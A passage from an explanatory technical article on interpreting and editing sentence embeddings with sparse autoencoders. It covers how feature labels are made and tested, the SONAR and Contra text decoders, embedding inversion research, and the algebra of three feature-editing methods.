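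SAE features should be somewhat less prone to this, because a feature can be zero on every sentence in a collection, whereas a neuron always has ten sentences that activate it most. But the choice of text still affects the labels. Jiang and colleagues improved their searches by relabelling the same features on different text.

The examples can share a superficial clue as well as the property a researcher has in mind. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. For each of the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they inserted a few words associated with the feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning. This raised the values of 45 to 90% of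 the candidates, though some of the increases were small.

For 248 of the features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but raised the feature above half its highest value on the original solutions. It also rephrased the solutions, keeping the reasoning, until the value fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tracked reasoning reliably. Ma and colleagues give the example of a supposed reasoning feature that activates on a complaint beginning "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise" but not on a proof that begins by assuming *x* is rational. Under their strict standard, a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to phrasing would fail. Reasoning could also be spread across many features, but "reasoning" would still be the wrong label for any of these.

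### What a feature does to the output

A label drawn from examples describes when a feature is active. People who want to edit text need to know what changing the feature does, which may not match the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested how well OpenAI's neuron labels described both. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the labels named.

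*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model produce more words about war. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a reader who knew only one would not guess the other.

Two methods produce output-based descriptions of a feature. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature should promote. Token change clamps the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random snippets, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

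To test a description, the researchers generated three sets of text, one with the described feature amplified and two with other features amplified. A language model then picked the set that best matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, labels based on the examples that activated the feature most strongly led to the correct choice 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. The example-based labels were better at predicting which sentences would activate a feature. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

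The output-based descriptions also helped to activate features that Neuronpedia had listed as dead, many of which had just not been tested on the right text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts built from these descriptions and tokens to activate 62% of the dead features they tried in one type of SAE, but only 9.1% in another.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, label features using only the weights, without example texts or a language model. As in vocabulary projection, they read off the tokens that a feature promotes. They also compare the pattern that the SAE's encoder uses to detect the feature with the model's vector for each input token, to find which words should activate it. They then check whether the top tokens form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed,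 but the share depends on thresholds that they set by hand. The prediction held up when they set features to zero. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar feature that had failed.

Some features promote no coherent group of words, but setting them to zero changes which earlier tokens the next layer draws information from. Neither a label made from example texts nor a list of promoted words would reveal this role.

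### Testing and revising labels

In the methods so far, a language model writes the label once. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that tests and revises its labels for up to ten rounds. It uses the current label to write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt. A label that succeeds on 100% of the first kind and 50% of the second scores 67%, rather than the simple average of 75%, so a broad label's success on the first kind does not fully offset its false alarms on the second. The agent also amplifies the feature, describes the words the feature promotes, and tries to explain how they relate to the text that activates it.

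On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, revision raised the input score from 82.1% to 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The output descriptions scored 66.7% on a separate measure, compared with 27.8% for token change. The process used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature. At that rate, Lee's dictionary of 8,000 features would need about 6 billion. The model that wrote the labels also did much of the scoring. A different model agreed with 87.1% of its pass-or-fail decisions on output descriptions.

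Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the features. One of these is active on building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". For the remaining 7%, the two descriptions had no clear connection. One of these features is active on the word "progress" and promotes British usage such as "whilst".

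These figures are for features inside a language model as it generates text. Turning an edited sentence embedding into text takes a whole decoder rather than a single matrix, so the direct way to find out what one of its features does is to change the feature and read the decoded text.

### Reading the labels of one sentence

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis and separate three claims that it might support. A feature labelled "positive sentiment" may predict that a text is positive, it may make the model write more positively when amplified, or it may be what the model uses to determine sentiment. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a list of active features bears only on the first. Even for that claim, a user should check the list against the sentence.

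Lee gives a list that shows why. He ran one of his own sentences through the SAE with about 8,000 features. It remarks that it is "interesting to look at which features activate strongly for a particular text input". The labels of the top features were roughly these:

- mentions of a specific thing or condition, for example with the word "particular"
- the formatting of text
- interest in exploring something further
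- intensity or emotionality, for example in the phrase "activate strongly"

The sentence does refer to something particular and express interest, but it isn't about formatting, though it contains the word "text", or emotional, though it contains the word "strongly". Someone who saw only the list could therefore mistake it for an excited message about fonts. The list shows only that four features had high values and that GPT-4 judged each description to fit the sentences on which that feature was most active, not that this sentence has the four properties.

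A user can test a doubtful label by rewriting the sentence, much as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning. The user can replace "strongly" with "often" and embed the sentence again, then embed an emotional sentence without such an adverb, such as "I can't bear to lose her". If the feature's value drops to zero for the edited sentence and is also zero for the emotional one, the feature probably responds to words like "strongly", and the label should not include "emotionality".

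## How is a vector turned back into a sentence?

Most embedding models cannot turn a vector back into text. They have only an encoder, which is trained just to place similar texts close together, and that is enough for search. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that recovering the text is difficult because text consists of separate tokens while the embedding space is continuous. No formula converts a point in that space into the sentence it came from, and trying every candidate is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token sequences.

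### What a text autoencoder adds

A text autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, connected by a single vector, *z*. This vector is called the bottleneck because everything the decoder receives about the text passes through it. The decoder in an ordinary translation model can instead use a separate vector for every input token.

The decoder writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, based on the vector and on the tokens it has already written. Training lowers the loss

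$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, z)$$

where *y_t* is the correct token at step *t*. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The decoder chooses each word using the vector and the text it has written so far. After "Halifax, Nova", the next word is almost certainly "Scotia", whatever the vector contains. Using the earlier text makes the output fluent, but it also means that a correct word doesn't prove that the vector contained it.

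### Contra and SONAR

Lee's Contra models are modified versions of T5, a Google model with an encoder and a decoder. According to *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, an online guide, Lee compressed the encoder's final output into a single vector and passed only that vector to the decoder. He trained the models to reproduce text from part of Wikipedia.

SONAR's training was larger and more complicated, because its main purpose was translation. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) started from a translation model for 200 languages with 24 layers in the encoder and 24 in the decoder. They averaged the encoder's output vectors over all tokens to get one vector of 1,024 numbers. They chose the average because taking the maximum of each coordinate produced a different range of values from the one the decoder was trained on, and using the final token's vector made training unstable.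 When they trained on translation alone, using a single vector lowered scores for translation into English only from 35.2 to 33.2.

Those scores are BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of words the output shares with a reference text. The full loss for SONAR has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{similarity}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{denoising}}$$

The translation term is the loss above, with a sentence in one language as the input and its translation as the correct output. It rewards the encoder for keeping the meaning of a sentence, since the decoder may have to express that meaning in any of 200 languages. It also encourages a sentence and its translation to have similar vectors, but doesn't require it.

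The similarity term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, so minimizing it directly pulls the two vectors together. If it were the only term, the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same vector, which would be useless. The other terms prevent this because the decoder could not tell sentences apart if their vectors were identical.

For the denoising term, the encoder receives a damaged version of a sentence and the decoder reconstructs the original in the same language. This encourages the encoder to keep details of wording in the vector. Copying undamaged sentences would also encourage this, but it is so easy to learn that it can dominate training.

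Duquenne and colleagues tested several combinations on the round trip, in which the model encodes a sentence and decodes it into the same language. They also measured how often a search by vector failed to find a sentence's English translation among decoys, some of which differed from the correct translation only in a name or a number.

| Training loss | Round-trip BLEU | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|
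| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and 0.1 × denoising | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and 0.1 × similarity | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| All three terms (SONAR) | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with further decoder training | 41.7 | 15.2% |

With plain copying, the round trip was almost perfect, so 1,024 numbers are enough to store a sentence nearly word for word. But the vectors of a sentence and its translation moved apart, and the search usually failed. Duquenne and colleagues accepted a less exact round trip to get vectors organized by meaning. Someone who wants to edit sentences faces a similar choice, because a model that copies perfectly may not have convenient directions for changing a sentence's meaning.

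The last row of the table comes from training only the decoder for longer. Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder, took a random point between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and trained the decoder to write the translation from that point. The round-trip score rose by 9.3 points even though the encoder's vectors stayed the same. A poor reconstruction can therefore result from a weak decoder as well as a poor vector.

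In 2026 Meta released a successor, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), built from the language model Llama 3.2 1B. It still uses 1,024 numbers per sentence. The main change to the loss is that a contrastive term replaces the squared distance. This term pulls translations together and also pushes other sentences away, some of them near-copies with a different meaning. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these include versions with "not" or with "12 special mission units". Across about 200 languages, failed searches in the same kind of test fell from 15.3% for SONAR to 6.1%. The new decoder also translated into English better than SONAR's. These improvements should help with edits to small but important words, though translation scores don't measure how closely the new model reproduces a sentence in its original language.

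### How faithful is the round trip?

BLEU penalizes harmless paraphrases, so a score of 41.7 is better than it sounds. It is also an average over 200 languages, many of which have little training text. Duquenne and colleagues show an English sentence about a diabetes researcher in Nova Scotia. The decoded version keeps his name, university and both posts, but changes "chair" to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". The students who swapped "dog" for "cat" in SONAR's vectors worked with about 300 English sentences, mostly short, and found informally that these seemed to be reproduced word for word.

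Contra appears to be much less exact than SONAR, though the evidence is a single informal test. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tested both on one paragraph about the models themselves. SONAR returned it almost unchanged. Contra kept its general form but replaced the model names with "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded", and changed the dimensions 1024 and 1536 to 1025 and 536.

Longer texts are harder to recover, since the vector stays the same size. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) needed to represent whole documents as sequences of SONAR vectors, so they measured round-trip quality on about 500,000 sentences. Quality was clearly worse for sentences of more than 250 characters, and they decided to split any longer than 200. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longest sentences probably included badly formatted text that the software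 had failed to divide, and scientific prose, which is difficult for other reasons.

An edit also moves the vector to a place where no real sentence may have put it, so it matters how far a vector can move before the decoder fails. The only direct figure for SONAR comes from another informal test, which the review's author described in a comment. He added random noise to SONAR vectors, and the output began to break when the noise was more than about half as long as the vector, or when the cosine between the old and new vectors fell below about 0.9. These are really the same limit. Random noise in 1,024 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector, and perpendicular noise of half its length gives a cosine of

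$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

He had not tested this deeply, and the limit varied a lot between texts.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used this tolerance to generate paraphrases of questions. It sampled vectors around a question's SONAR vector and decoded them, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Some of the results were not valid paraphrases and had to be filtered out. Neither result shows how large a feature edit can safely be. Noise spreads a small change over all directions, whereas an edit puts the whole change into one direction that the decoder may be especially sensitive to. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2026) found that some of SONAR's dimensions are more sensitive to disturbance than others.

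### Recovering text from an ordinary embedding

Contra and SONAR come with decoders. For an embedding model without one, a researcher can train another model, called an inverter, to recover the text. Most work on inverters comes from privacy research, since companies often store embeddings believing that nobody can read them. Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words.

John Morris and colleagues went much further in 2023 with vec2text, which makes a guess and then improves it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe the steps:

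1. A small network converts the embedding into 16 artificial token vectors, and a T5 model writes a first guess from them.
2. The original embedding model embeds the guess.
3. A second T5 model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between the two and the text of the guess. It writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the guess stops getting closer to the target.

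Vec2text requires only the ability to embed new texts with the embedding model, not access to the model's internals. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. For an OpenAI embedding model of the time, it recovered 60% of 32-token texts but only 8% of 128-token texts.

Elaasar and Lopes trained the same system on newer embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They counted a text as recovered if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the system recovered 47.4% of instructions about health, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The rates for Mistral's embedding model were lower in every category, including 31.6% for health and 18.5% for general instructions. These figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those of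 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one guess at each step, while Morris and colleagues used up to 50 corrections and kept several guesses.

The differences between categories may reflect the inverter as much as the embeddings. Many health questions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete from very little information. When Elaasar and Lopes had a language model reword the general instructions, the recovery rate for the OpenAI model fell from 24.5% to 19.8%, perhaps because the new wording was less predictable. They did not test the inverter without an embedding or with the embedding of a different text, so they could not tell how much of the recovered text came from the vector and how much the inverter guessed.

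Adding noise to stored embeddings is a weaker defence against inversion than it once seemed. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) explains that noise pushes a vector away from the region where the vectors of real texts lie, so the ordinary corrector tries to match a vector that no text can produce. Its method uses a trained network to move the vector back towards that region before inversion starts. On noisy embeddings, its BLEU score was about two and a half times that of vec2text.

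Inversion lets researchers edit embeddings even from models that have no decoder of their own. *ctELM* (2026), for example, trains language models to decode and manipulate existing embeddings of clinical trials. But repeated correction can work against an edit, because the corrector searches for a real text whose embedding is as close as possible to the target. If no text matches the edited vector, the closest one may lack the intended change. Removing noise first could make this worse, because a network trained to undo random changes might also undo a deliberate one.

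### Fluent text can hide a damaged vector

A damaged sentence vector often decodes into a fluent sentence with a different meaning, so the damage can be hard to see in the output. Duquenne and colleagues warn that a decoder may use language patterns it has learned to fill in information missing from the vector. Recovering the original sentence after encoding and decoding it can therefore overstate how much information the vector holds.

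In informal examples from *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, encoding and decoding text with SONAR corrected some grammar but also changed the meaning of a sentence. "This paragraphs" became "these paragraphs", and "if each are encoded" became "if each is encoded". Another sentence said that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English, but the output had the text decoded into French and encoded into English. This output was equally fluent, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

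The decoder can override an edit in the same way. The students working on SONAR tried to change the verb "bit" to "apple" in "dog a bit dog b", and got "dog a likes dog b". The edit removed "bit", but the decoder put another verb in its place, as the grammar required. Small edits may have no visible effect. Duquenne and colleagues note that a deep decoder can more easily turn different vectors into the same sentence, which is why an earlier system used a shallow one. With a 24-layer decoder, changing a feature could move the vector a fair distance before any word changes. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence that the feature has the wrong label.

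The simplest check that helps to separate the effects of the edit from those of the decoder is to decode the unedited vector as well, then compare the edited output with that result instead of the original sentence. When Lee turned his statement into a question, the new sentence lost the claim about combining edits. If Contra also drops that claim when it decodes the unedited vector, editing the feature did not cause the loss.

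The other check is to embed the decoded sentence again and compare the result with the vector that produced it. A large gap means the sentence doesn't match the vector's meaning. Allesiardo and colleagues used consistency across repeated encoding and decoding to detect faulty SONAR outputs accurately. After a feature edit, a researcher can also run the new embedding through the SAE to see whether the chosen feature is now active. Re-embedding works less well for small differences in meaning. If the encoder gives nearly the same vector to a sentence and its reverse, as it might with the French and English example, embedding the output again will not reveal the mistake.

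## How is a sentence edited through its features?

To edit a sentence through its features, a researcher changes its embedding and decodes the result. The change should make one feature strong enough to show in the new text without changing the others. These aims conflict because feature directions overlap. For example, Lee notes that "Discussion of economics" and "Mentions of the US government" often occur together. An embedding model can save space by giving them similar directions, since confusing them does little harm in most sentences. But adding a lot of the government feature may then bring in economics too.

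Lee tried three ways of changing the embedding, which he called addition, SAE intervention and feature gradients.

### Prism's three edit methods

Let *x* be the embedding of the original sentence and *x′* the edited embedding. The SAE gives feature *j* the value *f_j*, and that feature's direction is *d_j*, one column of the decoder matrix *W_d*.

Addition moves the embedding along this direction by a chosen amount *α*:

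$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Lee used this method to turn his statement about semantic edits into a question. The method needs only the feature's direction, so it doesn't adjust for how strong the feature already is in the sentence.

SAE intervention uses the whole SAE:

1. Encode *x* to get the list of feature values *f*, and decode *f* to get the reconstruction *x̂*.
2. Replace *f_j* with the wanted value *v* and leave every other value as it is. Call the new list *f′*.
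3. Decode *f′*.
4. Add the reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, to the result.

In one line:

$$x' = W_d f' + b_d + (x - \hat{x})$$

Without step 4, the edited embedding would lack everything that the SAE failed to explain. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on 1.4 million image embeddings and used an image generator to turn edited embeddings back into images. The SAE explained 88% of the variance, but images made from its reconstructions looked worse, so he added the reconstruction error back in every edit.

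Neither method checks its own result. If a researcher encodes *x′* with the SAE again, feature *j* may not have the value *v*, and other features may have changed. Feature gradients corrects the embedding until the SAE's readings are close to the wanted ones. The researcher writes a target list *t*, in which *t_j* is *v* and every other value is the same as in the original sentence. The method then looks for an embedding that makes this loss small:

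$$L(x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f_i(x') - t_i\big)^2$$

Here *f_i*(*x′*) is the SAE's value for feature *i* in the edited embedding, and *m* is the number of features. The search uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, but it changes only the embedding and keeps the SAE fixed. Lee starts from the result of addition and takes 500 small steps. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2025) uses a related method inside a language model, but targets the typical features of a style instead of individually chosen values.

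Starting from addition also helps because the chosen feature is then usually active. ReLU passes no gradient to an inactive feature, so gradient descent can't raise it, which is also why dead features don't recover during training. Any feature of the original sentence that addition has pushed down to zero still has this problem.

Lee's published code for feature gradients compares the current readings with an argument named `original_features`, a name that could mislead anyone who reuses the code. The function does what Lee describes when the caller passes in the wanted values. If the caller passes in the unedited sentence's values instead, the loss is lowest at the original embedding, and the 500 steps tend to undo the edit. Lee probably passed in the wanted values, since a comment in the code refers to the "desired feature dictionary" and his edited text is clearly different from the original.

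### The nautical edit

Lee compared the three methods on a two-sentence description of his own work. It mentions research on knowledge representation and creative work, "aided by machine understanding of language", and software that helps people think. He added the feature "Nautical terms and situations". These are extracts from the results:

| Version | Opening | Topic of the research | Ending |
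|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "This research investigates" | "knowledge representation and creative work" | "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" |
| Addition | "Her research investigates" | "shipboard knowledge and understanding" | "navigate faster and more dreamily" |
| SAE intervention | "This research venture investigates" | "human knowledge and navigating under sail" | "more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
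| Feature gradients | "This research lab investigates" | "maritime exploration and art and human knowledge" | "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

All three versions are clearly nautical. Lee thought that addition lost much of the original phrasing, that SAE intervention stayed closer to it, and that feature gradients preserved much of the wording and sentence structure. The texts only partly support this ranking. The original has 20 content words, not counting words such as "the" and "more". Addition and feature gradients each kept 7 of them, while SAE intervention kept 9. Feature gradients did better at preserving the structure of the last few words, where "swimmers" replaces "dreamers" and little else changes.

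Some of the damage may not come from the feature. The original is in the first person, but all three versions are about an unnamed woman. Part of Lee's edit for "Presence of randomness or unpredictability" is also about an unnamed woman, "she", who helps her collaborators. Decoding the unedited embedding would show whether Contra makes this change even without an edit, but Lee does not give that result.

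### Why SAE intervention is a form of addition

Lee expected SAE intervention to be cleaner than addition because the SAE has learned to undo some of the interference between features. The algebra does not support this. Because the decoder is a plain sum, changing *f_j* to *v* only moves the reconstruction by (*v* − *f_j*) times *d_j*, and the formula for the intervention becomes

$$x' = \underbrace{W_d f + b_d}_{\hat{x}} + (v - f_j)\, d_j + x - \hat{x} = x + (v - f_j)\, d_j$$

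The reconstruction cancels out, leaving addition with *α* = *v* − *f_j*. O'Neill and colleagues point out the same equivalence for edits that start from the reconstruction instead of the original embedding. The edit uses only the encoder's reading of feature *j*, and only to set how far the embedding moves. The encoder's readings of the other features have no effect on the edit, even though the encoder may well have learned to undo interference.

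A better choice of distance can still make an edit cleaner. Suppose a feature already has a value of 1.5 and the researcher wants 2. SAE intervention adds 0.5 of the direction, whereas adding 2 would overshoot and cause four times as much interference. The method is also convenient for removing a feature, because setting *v* to zero subtracts exactly the value the encoder gave it. But with an L1 penalty, the encoder's value is too low. In the earlier example of shrinkage, a feature with a true strength of 3 had a value of 2.5, so setting it to zero would leave 0.5 behind.

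Because an inactive feature has a value of zero, adding 2 to it and setting it to 2 give exactly the same embedding. A nautical feature should be inactive in a description of software research, yet Lee's two methods produced different texts. Perhaps he moved the embedding by different amounts, or the feature was slightly active, or the decoder chose some words at random. His list of examples also has a fourth nautical version, with the feature at 2.0, that matches none of the other three. The difference between the first two texts is therefore poor evidence that passing an edit through the SAE makes the edit more precise.

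### Interference in two dimensions

Unlike SAE intervention, feature gradients can move the embedding in a different direction from addition. Two features in a two-dimensional space are enough to show how. Let their directions be

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Both feature directions have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. Suppose the encoder measures each feature by taking the dot product of the embedding and the feature's direction (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results). The original embedding is (1, 0), so the readings are 1 for feature 1 and 0.6 for feature 2. The researcher wants to raise the second reading by 2, to 2.6, and keep the first at 1.

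Addition gives

$$(1, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

Feature 2 now has the intended value of 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6, but feature 1 has a value of 2.2, more than twice its original value.

SAE intervention gives the same result. The feature values 1 and 0.6 decode to (1.36, 0.48), so the reconstruction error is (−0.36, −0.48). Setting feature 2 to 2.6 changes the decoded vector to (2.56, 2.08), and adding the error gives (2.2, 1.6).

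The embedding (1, 2.5) makes the same edit without interference, since its reading is 1 for feature 1 and 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 for feature 2. Gradient descent can find it by starting from (2.2, 1.6). Only feature 1 is wrong there, so the first step goes back along *d*<sub>1</sub>, for example to (1.6, 1.6). This lowers feature 1 to 1.6 but also lowers feature 2 to 2.24. The next step has to correct both and reaches about (1.41, 1.74), where feature 1 is 1.41 and feature 2 is still 2.24. Further steps approach (1, 2.5). The cleaner edit moves the embedding by 2.5 instead of 2, which could take it farther from the embeddings of real sentences, where the text decoder is less reliable.

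Whether (1, 2.5) is really the better edit depends on how the text decoder uses the embedding. The original was exactly 1 × *d*<sub>1</sub>, and addition produced 1 × *d*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *d*<sub>2</sub>, which is the original content plus the new feature and nothing else. The supposedly clean embedding works out as

$$(1, 2.5) = -0.875\, d_1 + 3.125\, d_2$$

In these terms, the edit has removed feature 1 and added some of its opposite. The interference after addition comes from the simple way the encoder measures features. An encoder that took the dot product with (1, −0.75) for feature 1 and (0, 1.25) for feature 2 would give 1 and 0 for the original, and 1 and 2 after addition. This would leave no interference for feature gradients to correct.

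Trained encoders can learn patterns like these. Moving an embedding by *α* along *d_j* changes the score of feature *i*, before ReLU, by

$$\alpha\, (w_i \cdot d_j)$$

where *w_i* is the encoder's pattern for feature *i*, one row of *W_e*. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, emphasize that this effect need not be the same in both directions, so an edit to feature *j* can disturb feature *i* more than the reverse. For the largest of the three main computer-science SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained, the average cosine between a feature's encoder pattern and its direction was 0.57. If the encoder had used the feature directions themselves, it would have been 1. The cosine also tended to be slightly lower for features that overlapped more with another feature, as one would expect if the encoder had adapted to reduce interference.

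Feature gradients therefore optimizes the features that the SAE computes from the embedding, and the text decoder may produce text that doesn't match them. A steering experiment suggests some caution about such calculations. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) compared a simple steering vector with one calculated to have the ideal effect on the features. The calculated vector scored lower for all nine goals, including 0.07 against 0.54 for text about London.

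### More features than dimensions

With two features in two dimensions, an exact solution exists for any pair of readings. A third feature changes this. Let its direction be (0, 1), and suppose that its reading should stay at its original value of 0. The targets for features 1 and 2 already fix the embedding at (1, 2.5), and there the third reading is 2.5. No embedding meets all three targets, so feature gradients has to settle for the smallest total error:

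| Embedding | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.2, 1.6), from addition | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| (1, 2.5), exact for features 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| (1.6, 0.8), smallest error | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 |

The best compromise halves the error from addition but also weakens the edit. Feature 2 rises by 1 instead of 2 because the loss gives the chosen feature no extra weight.

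An SAE with 8,000 features and embeddings of 1,024 numbers has the same problem on a larger scale. The researcher can adjust only 1,024 numbers to match 8,000 target values, so most target lists match no embedding. ReLU helps a little because it turns negative scores into zero, and nearly all the target values are zero. A gentle edit may therefore have an exact solution. A strong edit is more likely to push some of the thousands of inactive features above zero, and correcting one of these can disturb others. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes this difficulty in a related calculation. Raising a feature's coefficient can cancel the interference in that feature's reading but may change the readings of others, so the calculation adjusts all the coefficients together.

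TopK SAEs have a stricter limit. If an SAE always keeps 64 features and a researcher activates one more without removing any, the target has 65 non-zero values. The encoder never returns more than 64, so no embedding can match the target exactly.

O'Neill and colleagues used their TopK SAEs to try a version of feature gradients that adjusts the feature list instead of the embedding. At each step they decoded the list, encoded the result again and compared the new feature values with the target. Over ten steps the match improved when they activated a random inactive feature, but not when they set a random active feature to zero, so the method may be less useful for removing content than for adding it. They compared only feature values and did not test whether the corrected embeddings would produce better text or search results.

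Overlap between two directions also does more harm in some sentences than in others. Costa and Tolooshams measure the "effective interference" between features *i* and *j* as a product:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

Here *ρ* is the overlap of the two directions, *π* is the fraction of inputs on which both features are active, and *M* is the average product of their values on those inputs. If two features are never active together, their effective interference is zero, however much their directions overlap. In experiments on a small language model, SAEs with constrained encoders mainly reduced the overlap between features that were active together.

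An edit can combine features that rarely occurred together in the training data. Sailing and software interfaces seldom appear in the same sentence, so their features could still overlap after training without causing many errors. The overlap starts to matter when someone adds a sailing feature to a sentence about software. Edits that combine unrelated subjects may therefore have more interference than the SAE's performance on ordinary sentences suggests.

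After hundreds of edits, Lee found that addition worked best for broad features such as topic, voice and style, while feature gradients worked best for narrow changes such as adding a particular word or number. He suggests that a sentence about a broad topic should express many related features, so some of addition's side effects are useful. The compromise in the table may be another reason, since a method that weakens the chosen feature will struggle to change the subject of a whole sentence. Lee did not compare the methods systematically, so the pattern is uncertain.

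### French, baking and combined edits

Lee applied several other features to the same description of his research. With "Written in French language" at 2.0, the decoder wrote two sentences of broken French that contained the English word "theory" and the non-existent form "accompagners". Lee was surprised that it worked at all, because most of Contra's training text had been filtered for English. The edit also changed much of the content. The new text mentions game theory and literature, which are not in the original, and leaves out the original's clearer thinkers and prolific dreamers.

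The "Sweet Treats and Baking" feature at 2.0 produced a single sentence about "the creativity of ice cream and sweets" and dropped the second sentence. A lower value of 1.0 was enough for "Quotation followed by commentary", which put part of the text in quotation marks and added a remark after it. These feature values do not have the same meaning in another SAE. Even within one SAE, a value of 2 may be extreme for one feature and ordinary for another.

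To combine edits by addition, a researcher adds several directions at once:

$$x' = x + \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \alpha_3 d_3$$

Lee combined features for baking and sailing with "Historical analysis and commentary". The new sentence links research into Atlantic shipwrecks to "modern food and cake decorations" and ends with the craft of "sailing and vanilla". All three themes are present and combine well with one another, and Lee takes examples like this as a sign that edits combine cleanly. But the edit replaced most of the original sentence instead of modifying it, leaving only "research" from its 20 content words.

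One likely reason is that several edits together move the embedding farther than a single edit does. If three directions of length 1 are at right angles, adding 2 of each moves the embedding by about 3.5, compared with 2 for one edit. Each addition also interferes with other features, and these effects can add up in the same unrelated feature.

Vectors give the same sum in any order, so the order of additions does not matter. With SAE intervention it can. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the researcher wants feature 1 at 2 and feature 2 at 2.6. The result depends on when the encoder reads the values:

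- Changing both values in the original list gives (3.2, 1.6), where both features read 3.2.
- Setting feature 2, encoding again and then setting feature 1 gives (2, 1.6), where they read 2 and 2.48.
- Setting feature 1 before feature 2 gives (2.84, 1.12), where they read 2.84 and 2.6.

In the last two cases, the first edit changes the other feature's measured value, so the second edit adds a different amount. A text editor with a slider for each feature would need a rule for handling this, or the same slider positions could produce different sentences.

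Lee acknowledged that he had picked his examples by hand and had not studied the features systematically. He thought the method could not yet compete with prompting a larger model for general editing. His examples show that a single direction can transfer a theme, a language or a sentence form to new text, but not how often an edit works or how much of the original it usually preserves.

Daujotas came closer to a systematic test, though with images. He applied 200 randomly chosen features to a standard picture, and a human rater judged that 88% of the results clearly showed the intended change. The edits were very strong, at 7.5 times the highest value found in the data, and the test did not measure what else changed in the picture. Users of his tool could combine hundreds of edits, but one reader who tried it reported that edits easily went too far and broke the images.

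### Editing a search query

Researchers can test edits with search instead of a text decoder, whose bias toward fluent text can hide or undo a change. A search system embeds the user's query and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest, so the effect of editing the query's embedding appears directly in the results.

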